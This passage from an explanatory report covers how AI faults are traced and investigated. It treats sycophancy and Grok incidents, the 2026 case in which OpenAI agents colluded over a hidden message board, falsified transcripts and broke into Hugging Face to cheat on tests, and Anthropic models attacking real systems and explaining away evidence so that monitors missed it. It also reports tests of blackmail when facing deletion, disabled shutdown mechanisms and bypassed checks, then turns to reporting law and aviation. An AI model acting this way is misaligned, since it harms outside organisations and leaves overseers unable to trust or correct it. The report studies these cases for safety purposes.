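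| Originating stage | Reinforcement learning, probably | Reinforcement learning, perhaps reinforced by fine-tuning data | Serving | Product settings, product code and system prompt |
| Missed check | Sycophancy test; testers' doubts | Comparison of word use between models | Quality tests on live servers | Broader evaluations; staff use of the public build |
| Repair | Prompt change, then rollback | New rewards and filtered data; a prompt line for GPT-5.5 | Routing fix, rollbacks, exact method | Two reversals and a bug fix |
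| Time from release to first effective repair | 3 days | About 4 months | 8 to 30 days | 4 to 34 days |

A complaint that answers have got worse gives little indication of which stage is at fault. The two Anthropic cases began with almost the same complaint, but one set of faults was in the servers and the other was in the product. Specific symptoms were more helpful. Thai characters in an English answer suggest a problem in how the model's words are chosen, and any engineer with access to the outputs can count mentions of goblins.

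Overlapping faults misled investigators in both of Anthropic's cases because complaints continued after one fault ended. If an engineer had suspected the lower reasoning effort and restored the old default on 27 March, users would have kept complaining because of the caching bug released the day before, and the engineer might have rejected a correct explanation. The prompt line went live six days after the caching fix, so it could only have made a solved problem seem to return.

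Companies seem to have acted faster when a fault affected more people at once. The flattery reached every user within two days, and OpenAI acted within three. The routing error affected less than 1% of requests for over three weeks, too few for a small sample to reveal.

In all four cases, people noticed the problem before the company's routine tests detected it. Faults that tests catch before release never become public reports, so these cases don't show that users are better than tests at finding faults. In the flattery case, users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up but also complained about them in writing, and only the written complaints described the problem.

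### An investigation without a main cause

Some investigations have less clear results than these four cases. In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI had a small team spend a week solely on proposing explanations and testing them one at a time. The team found several small problems but no large one.

OpenAI began by simplifying the system. All employees switched to the same set-up as customers, and engineers removed more than 60 settings that turned features on and off. A new feedback command let them trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also built a statistical model of which users kept coming back, using details such as software version, hardware and time of day. Using this model and direct tests,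 they found signs of slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI withdrew.

Another problem came from how people used Codex. When a conversation grows too long, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell as summaries accumulated within a session, and a growing share of sessions included them. Average quality could therefore decline without any new bug.

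The team also traced Codex's occasional mid-sentence language switches to a bug in the software that restricts which words the model may choose. The bug affected under 0.25% of sessions, and its symptom resembled the stray Thai in Claude's answers. Other leads revealed no further causes. Engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface that passes requests to the model and found two extra line breaks in the input, but further analysis showed that these did no harm.

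Even this search missed a fault, which an outside developer traced to a security step that ran whenever the program started (johnzfitch, 2026, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*). The developer says the fault had been in public releases since 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and remained there until the developer reported it in January 2026. The fault can't have started the complaints, which began around the launch of a new model in mid-September, but it may have added to them.

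### xAI's account of Grok's July 2025 posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening xAI promised to remove the posts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI also mentioned updating the model, which suggested a fault in training. Musk gave another explanation the next day, saying that Grok had been too compliant with users.

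Days later xAI traced the posts to the code update that had restored old instructions. Its engineers ran ablations and blamed three passages, Engadget reported. These told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. On this account the fault originated in the system prompt, and Musk had been partly right about Grok's compliance, since an instruction to match a post's tone makes a chatbot echo the tone of extremist posts. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It has not released the rates of hateful replies with and without each passage.

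The statement also left out a deliberate change to Grok's public instructions. PolitiFact notes that over the holiday weekend just before the posts, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The posts may have come from the old instructions, the new one or the combination. Testing the prompt with both, with neither and with each alone would show which.

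Because xAI had published its prompts, outsiders could do part of this work. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, the prompt changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Asked which political side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt and named the left under the 6 July prompt. The test shows that a few lines in a prompt can shift a model's answers without retraining. However, none of the questions invited praise of Hitler, so the test can't show whether the new instruction contributed to those posts.

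The fault also affected a newer xAI model, Grok 4, after the repair. When someone asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation and the prompt change that followed. As with the goblins, a system's bad output became input for a later one, this time through a search tool instead of training data.

The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had already blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt for political answers in February and May. Three such failures in six months suggest weak control over who can change the prompt and what tests a change must pass. xAI's statement doesn't mention this weakness, which is hard to see in an account of any single failure.

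### What companies choose to publish

Companies decide which faults to write about, and most faults get far less attention than these. When about 10% of requests to several Claude models failed for part of 16 June 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) listed times and error rates but no cause. Engineers announced a fix at 18:00 UTC, but errors continued for another 80 minutes. Companies tend to publish a longer report when they can't ignore the complaints and can explain the fault. Published cases therefore make tracing look more successful than it probably is, and they leave out faults that users don't notice, such as wrong answers they believe.

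A company also has reasons to prefer some explanations to others, since an honest mistake is less embarrassing than a decision to save money. Anthropic said that it cleared old reasoning from idle sessions to reduce waiting times, but a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) suspected that the real aim was cutting costs. Nobody outside the company can determine its motive, and both explanations could be true, because processing less text is faster and cheaper.

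Outsiders can check some of the symptoms. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the assistant had shifted from reading code first towards editing it straight away. InfoQ judges that her findings fit Anthropic's three causes, although the company's report doesn't confirm all of her findings. They would also fit other causes, because session files record what the assistant did but not which server or setting was responsible. Another user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and that a workaround improved the results. The workaround targeted five suspected problems at once, so the improvement is weak evidence about any one of them.

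The reports are still quite useful. They contain admissions that a company would have little reason to invent, such as OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers, and thousands of users and employees could contradict a false account. They are more reliable on whether a named fault existed than on how much of the trouble it caused or whether there were other faults. The flattery case is the only one of the four in which journalists interviewed many insiders. The interviews supported OpenAI's main explanation, but they also revealed that the version OpenAI restored, which its report had described as having "more balanced responses", was sycophantic too.

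## Independent investigation of serious incidents and the duty to report them

In all of those cases the company investigated itself and decided how much to publish. That became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. The agents were taking internal tests of hacking skill, but the systems they broke into were real, and some of the agents ran on models that the public was also using.

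The larger incident involved OpenAI's agents, which should have been unable to contact one another or the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for ways to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve.

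Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes early calls for OpenAI to explain the attack, including how the agents had justified their actions. OpenAI promised a technical report when its review was finished.

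### What an investigation should answer

The evaluation group METR responded with a proposal for investigating such incidents, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and examine the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. In May it had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

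Some of METR's questions are about what happened. Investigators should establish which models took part, what conditions they were operating under, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They should also find out whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether they worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

METR's remaining questions are whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with its cause.

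To answer all this, investigators would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run every model involved, because a transcript shows only what an agent did, not what it would have done in a slightly different situation. METR also wants investigators to be able to search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. For the most thorough inquiries, it recommends the counterfactual test on parts of that data. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

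### The records investigators need

An agent can fail because of how developers built it, because of something it came across while working, or because it misunderstood its task. Investigators need different records to tell these causes apart. Activity logs show what the agent read, wrote and did. System documentation and access to the system show how developers trained and configured it. Investigators also need to know which tools the agent had and how they worked.

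Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files. If its log shows that it had just read a web page containing hidden instructions to delete them, the page is the likely cause. If the user had asked the agent to "clear out the old folder", it may have misunderstood. The log could also show a sensible command that deleted far more than it should have, which only the tool's documentation would explain. The developer usually holds the training records and the company using the agent often holds the logs, so both have to keep these records and hand them over when investigators ask.

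Replaying an incident requires at least the full message history and a saved copy of the files the agent was working with, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on investigating models' motives. The replay may still differ from the original if the agent used live websites that have since changed. The article suggests that a language model might simulate the websites' responses.

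### Confusion or intent

The same article gives an example of why motives matter. Suppose a developer catches a model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to speed up the program, the developer can block destructive commands until a user approves them. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the block, so the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection.

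The article calls this kind of inquiry *model forensics*. It classes a harmful action as a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the model knowingly acted against the user's intentions.

Worrying behaviour often has a more innocent explanation, and the article lists ten examples. In one test, Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% after researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to pursue its goals. In another test, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, but they stopped once researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The ten cases were chosen for their innocent explanations, so they can't show how often such explanations are correct, and an 18% rate of blackmail still needs explaining.

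Investigators usually start by forming hypotheses from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They then change one detail of the situation and run the model again many times. This applies the counterfactual test to the situation instead of the pipeline, so it needs no retraining. It shows what triggered the behaviour, but not which stage of training made the model prone to it.

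In one case study, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, had to add an automatic check to a program. The program already contained many errors, which stopped the model from saving its work. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, contrary to its instructions. It cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as would be expected if it was avoiding work. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

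The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. The model was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating than after doing the job properly. They concluded that it was avoiding work but found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly acting against the developer. They added that the model may have recognised the test or not understood it.

### Six days at OpenAI

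OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. On 29 July they settled on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The table compares the inquiry with METR's July list.

| METR's question | Did the inquiry cover it? |
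|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | Yes |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Yes |
| Did they conceal their actions or work together? | Yes |
| Which safeguards were active? | In part, but not how well they worked |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | No |
| Did training reinforce the behaviour? | No |
| Would the planned remedy deal with the cause? | No |

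OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but it invited them back twice, for a total of six days, because the first data they received had serious gaps. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that would tend to miss agents that had only exchanged messages. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

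To check how complete this collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the messages, although most of the transcripts had small gaps. They found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they caught were small, obvious experiments, and they acknowledge that more careful ones would have been harder to spot.

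Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators. They checked excerpts by hand where they could. A second reading by an unrelated model, such as an open one running on OpenAI's own computers, would have been a useful check.

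The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read the model's reasoning but not vary the situation to see whether its behaviour changed, so they couldn't do much of what model forensics requires.

### What happened before July

The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all its data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the outside report, describes much earlier events. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

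OpenAI gives more detail in a separate technical report. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents using the message board during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal server. The leaders who handled that outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

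OpenAI therefore had at least three chances to catch the problem before the attack, and it accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The investigators could not assess any of these missed chances, because the one in May came before the period they covered and their seven questions did not cover how OpenAI handled the two later ones.

OpenAI also looked for the cause in training and found that, during a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly tried to cheat by probing the systems around their tasks, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication also became more common, which OpenAI believes grew out of training that had taught agents to work in teams. Given these trends, the problems probably began in reinforcement learning, but the trends don't show which tasks or rewards were responsible.

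The test was also partly at fault. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues likewise concluded that impossible tasks had led agents to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI plans to isolate its test systems better, monitor more of its models' reasoning and set stricter alignment requirements throughout training. Better isolation should prevent a similar break-in even if OpenAI has misjudged the cause. But isolation won't stop a model from cheating on tasks that require internet access, so OpenAI also has to correct whatever in training encouraged the cheating.

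### The dispute over independence

Common Dreams quotes two critics, Arnold and Llerena, who say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, like the one that investigates air accidents in the US. Other critics object that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, and that investigators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. OpenAI did remove some details of how it had trained and used the research model, the kind that someone looking for the cause would want.

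The arrangement can be defended. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and listed the subjects they were not allowed to cover. They state that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also saw unredacted transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and their findings were unflattering to the company. They think the exercise sets "an excellent precedent". If they had insisted on full access, the public might have had only OpenAI's account.

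The restrictions only slightly weaken the outside account of what the agents did, because the investigators based it on a large collection of records that they tested for gaps. The restrictions matter much more for explaining what caused the agents' behavior, because the public still has to rely on OpenAI for that. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.

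Politicians have since asked about some of the subjects the inquiry left out. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, 15 states told it to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general opened a broader investigation. Senator Josh Hawley sent another 16 questions. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, by midian182, reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about earlier containment failures and the restrictions on the independent investigators. Politicians can ask about any subject in these letters, but OpenAI writes the answers, so the letters don't replace access to the model and its training data.

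### Anthropic's two scans

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

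The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, so the outside inquiry improved the company's own count before METR began investigating.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

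The second scan is much more convincing than the first because it did not depend on anyone knowing in advance which tests had internet access. Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that it is accurate, though. Even if those four were a random sample of serious incidents, its true detection rate could be as low as 40%. Planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents in the transcripts would give a better estimate. Having another developer's model repeat part of the review would also help, since Claude may share the blind spots of the Claude models it is checking.

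In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further, less serious incidents, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic described the effects as minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

### A diagnosis that Anthropic withdrew

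In July Anthropic called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value. Anthropic withdrew the diagnosis in September, saying that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

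In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge the environment real.

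Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The case doesn't fit neatly into either category of model forensics. The model did not clearly know it was doing harm, but its mistake was not innocent either, because it kept making the error that suited its task.

Two other models needed different diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might have helped. An internal research model had originally stopped on its own, which Anthropic counted in its favour in July, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

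The new diagnosis also changed what Anthropic had to fix. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, but a model that explains away inconvenient evidence could still do harm elsewhere and mislead monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

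Anthropic did not find a single cause in training. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common during training, so those tasks probably weren't rewarding it directly. Adding more tasks designed to improve alignment reduced the biased reasoning. It was easier to identify the missed check, a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic had never tested its models on one. In a later replication of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%.

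METR's agreement with Anthropic is considerably broader than the one with OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

### What the law requires

No US federal law requires developers to report incidents like these, but the EU, California and New York have rules of their own.

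| Rule | Who must report | Deadline after learning of the incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed in practice |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
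| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers that have signed it | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

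The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance throughout their lifetime and to investigate serious incidents. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule is valuable for tracing faults because a rushed repair can easily destroy the evidence. But in July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

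Matias and Zhang (2026) explain in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law also requires safety protocols, testing and regular audits, and that it sets up an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents.

Developers can also warn each other. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a voluntary agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but says it is unclear how they use it.

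The Hugging Face attack was an early test of these rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

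All these deadlines also start when the developer learns of an incident, so they would not have made Anthropic find its January incident any sooner than it did, in August.

### The argument over wider duties

GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies' own announcements, the companies that agents had attacked, outside researchers and government testers. Even when developers must report an incident, EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

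GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and better ways to identify whose agent did what. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them. GovAI also suggests trialling legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

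One objection to a duty to report is that the definition of an incident is unsettled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition but notes that there was no consensus as of July 2025. A broad definition could produce many reports. If one in 100,000 of the transcripts in Anthropic's second scan contained a near miss, Anthropic alone would have to file about 4,800. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, stresses getting actionable information to the right people in time, and large numbers of minor reports could make that harder.

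Wider reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since the company that searches hardest will have the most to report. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a voluntary review. If each had brought a fine, a competitor might have decided not to look. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Legal protection for early reports would help, but it wouldn't affect a company that never searches, so a law would also have to require some monitoring.

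Anthropic left the affected organisations out of its October report partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, though a confidential report to a regulator would largely avoid this risk. Anthropic also explained an incident within days and later withdrew its diagnosis. It makes more sense to require a short notice of the known facts first and an account of the cause later. The EU code takes a similar approach, with an initial report followed by updates until the developer has resolved the incident.

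A stronger objection is that independent investigations take a lot of money and expert time. The inquiry at OpenAI used $400,000 of computing credits and the time of many busy researchers without finding the cause. Few outsiders have the skills for this work, so a rule that covered every near miss would probably produce shallow investigations. GovAI's proposal covers only sufficiently serious cases, which is more realistic, but regulators would have to set the threshold.

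Not all the companies oppose new duties. The Next Web reports that OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Such a notice rule would have applied to the Hugging Face attack even though nobody was hurt.

Matias and Zhang object that laws aimed at frontier developers leave out much of the risk. New York's law defines a frontier model partly by the computing power used in training, but how much harm an agent can do also depends on its tools, its autonomy and where people use it. When someone else runs an open model, its developer may never learn that something went wrong. Matias and Zhang propose that reporting requirements cover everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that build and run the agents.

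## How aviation, medicine and the car industry audit and investigate

OpenAI's critics held up the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and some road accidents, as a model. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that certifies aircraft, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises airlines and manufacturers. It can compel people to testify and hand over documents, but it can't order repairs. It makes recommendations, and the FAA decides whether to act on them.

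Under the convention that governs international civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent more accidents, not to assign blame. US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. These rules give pilots and engineers less reason to hide mistakes, though prosecutors can still run their own inquiries.

### Flight recorders, near misses and fleet-wide orders

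An airliner's flight data recorder stores at least 25 hours of measurements, such as speed, height and the positions of the controls, and a second recorder captures the sound in the cockpit. Regulators decide in advance which measurements are required, so an airline can't choose after a crash which ones to keep.

Aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground, but the warning never reached TWA. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run a confidential reporting system for such cases since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. The system can't show how often a problem occurs,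 because people choose whether to report it.

When the FAA learns of an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*, which legally binds the operator of every US-registered aircraft of that type. One crash can therefore lead to repairs on thousands of aircraft.

Flying has become far safer under this regime. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, put the worldwide risk of death at one per 13.7 million passenger boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968–1977. Better engines, radar and training account for some of that. The share due to accident investigations can't be measured directly, because there is no record of the same years without them. But investigations did prompt some of the improvements. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when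 they are too close to the ground.

### How the 737 MAX passed its safety assessment

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157 people.

Flight recorder data from both aircraft pointed to the same software, MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It measured the aircraft's angle with a single sensor. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots pulled it back up more than 20 times before they lost control.

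Nearly everything except the sensor worked as designed. Investigators had to go back to the safety assessment to explain why Boeing had designed a system that could work against the pilots if one sensor failed. Raji and colleagues cite the aerospace standard for critical systems of at most one failure per billion hours of use. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm such a rate by flying the aircraft. Engineers calculate it from the parts' failure rates and how the parts depend on one another, so its accuracy depends on their assumptions.

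One assumption about pilots mattered most here. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) describes the reasoning:

1. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would quickly recognise the movement of the tail and correct it.
2. On that basis, it classed the failure in normal flight as "major" and not as "catastrophic".
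3. The rules forbid a design in which any single failure can be catastrophic, but they allow a single failure to cause a major hazard.
4. Boeing could therefore rely on one sensor.

Boeing had tested the first step in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. But it had not simulated the broken sensor, which in the real accidents also set off a shaking control column and false warnings about speed and height. The test pilots therefore did not face the combination of problems that the Lion Air crew did.

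Another warning came in 2012, when one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a US House committee. Boeing's assessment allowed about four seconds for a response.

The FAA's review should have caught this, but Boeing changed the design late. In 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds and let the system move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

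The fault therefore originated in the specification, and the missed check was a fresh assessment of the stronger MCAS.

### From the first crash to renewed certification

The FAA acted quickly after the Lion Air crash but chose a weak remedy. Within ten days it ordered airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure for switching off the tail's motor. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a repair, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

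Confidential reports did not prevent the second crash either. In a November 2018 report to NASA's system, a MAX captain called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but the complaint came from one pilot and did not identify the design flaw.

China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the FAA followed two days later. The FAA allowed flights again in November 2020, after 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree, activates only once per event, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls on the control column. The FAA also required new wiring and simulator training. The renewed review uncovered problems beyond MCAS, including a computer fault that FAA pilots found during simulator testing in June 2019.

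Even with recorders and legal powers, investigators disagreed about why the second aircraft's sensor gave a bad reading. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. They could still agree on the most urgent repair, because the new software protects against a false reading whatever its source.

The repair did not solve Boeing's wider problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. The NTSB found that factory workers had removed the panel and put it back without four bolts, and Boeing could not produce a record of the work, even though the industry has required such records for decades.

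### Reason's layers of defence

The best-known explanation of how a fault gets past many checks comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), he compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from *active failures*, which are mistakes by people working directly with the system, such as pilots or nurses. Others come from *latent conditions*, such as poor design or a shortage of staff, which may exist for years before anyone is hurt. Reason argues that organisations should focus more on latent conditions, because people will always make mistakes.

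The picture makes adding layers look safer than it may be. Suppose three checks each catch 90% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to every check. For each check still to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the rest, and the share of faults that get through is

$$0.05+0.95\times0.053^3\approx0.05.$$

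That is 50 times as many, although no single check has got worse. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o had this weakness because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings as the training. An auditor who finds several missed checks should ask whether they all missed the fault for the same reason.

### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects the layered picture of accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that models like Reason's still describe an accident as a sequence of failures, while in many accidents in complex systems, every part did what its designers specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. The likely explanation is that its legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the software, correctly following its rule, registered the vibration as a landing and shut off the engines while the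 craft was still high above the surface.

Her alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, whether a program, a pilot or a regulator, bases its actions on a model of what it controls and updates that model from feedback. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a controller's model is wrong.

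In the MAX case, the software, the pilots and the regulator each had a wrong model. MCAS had a false value for the aircraft's angle. The pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, at least before the first crash, so they could not correctly explain what the aircraft was doing. The FAA's engineers had an outdated description of MCAS, so they could not properly control Boeing's design. Replacing the sensor would have corrected only the false angle value.

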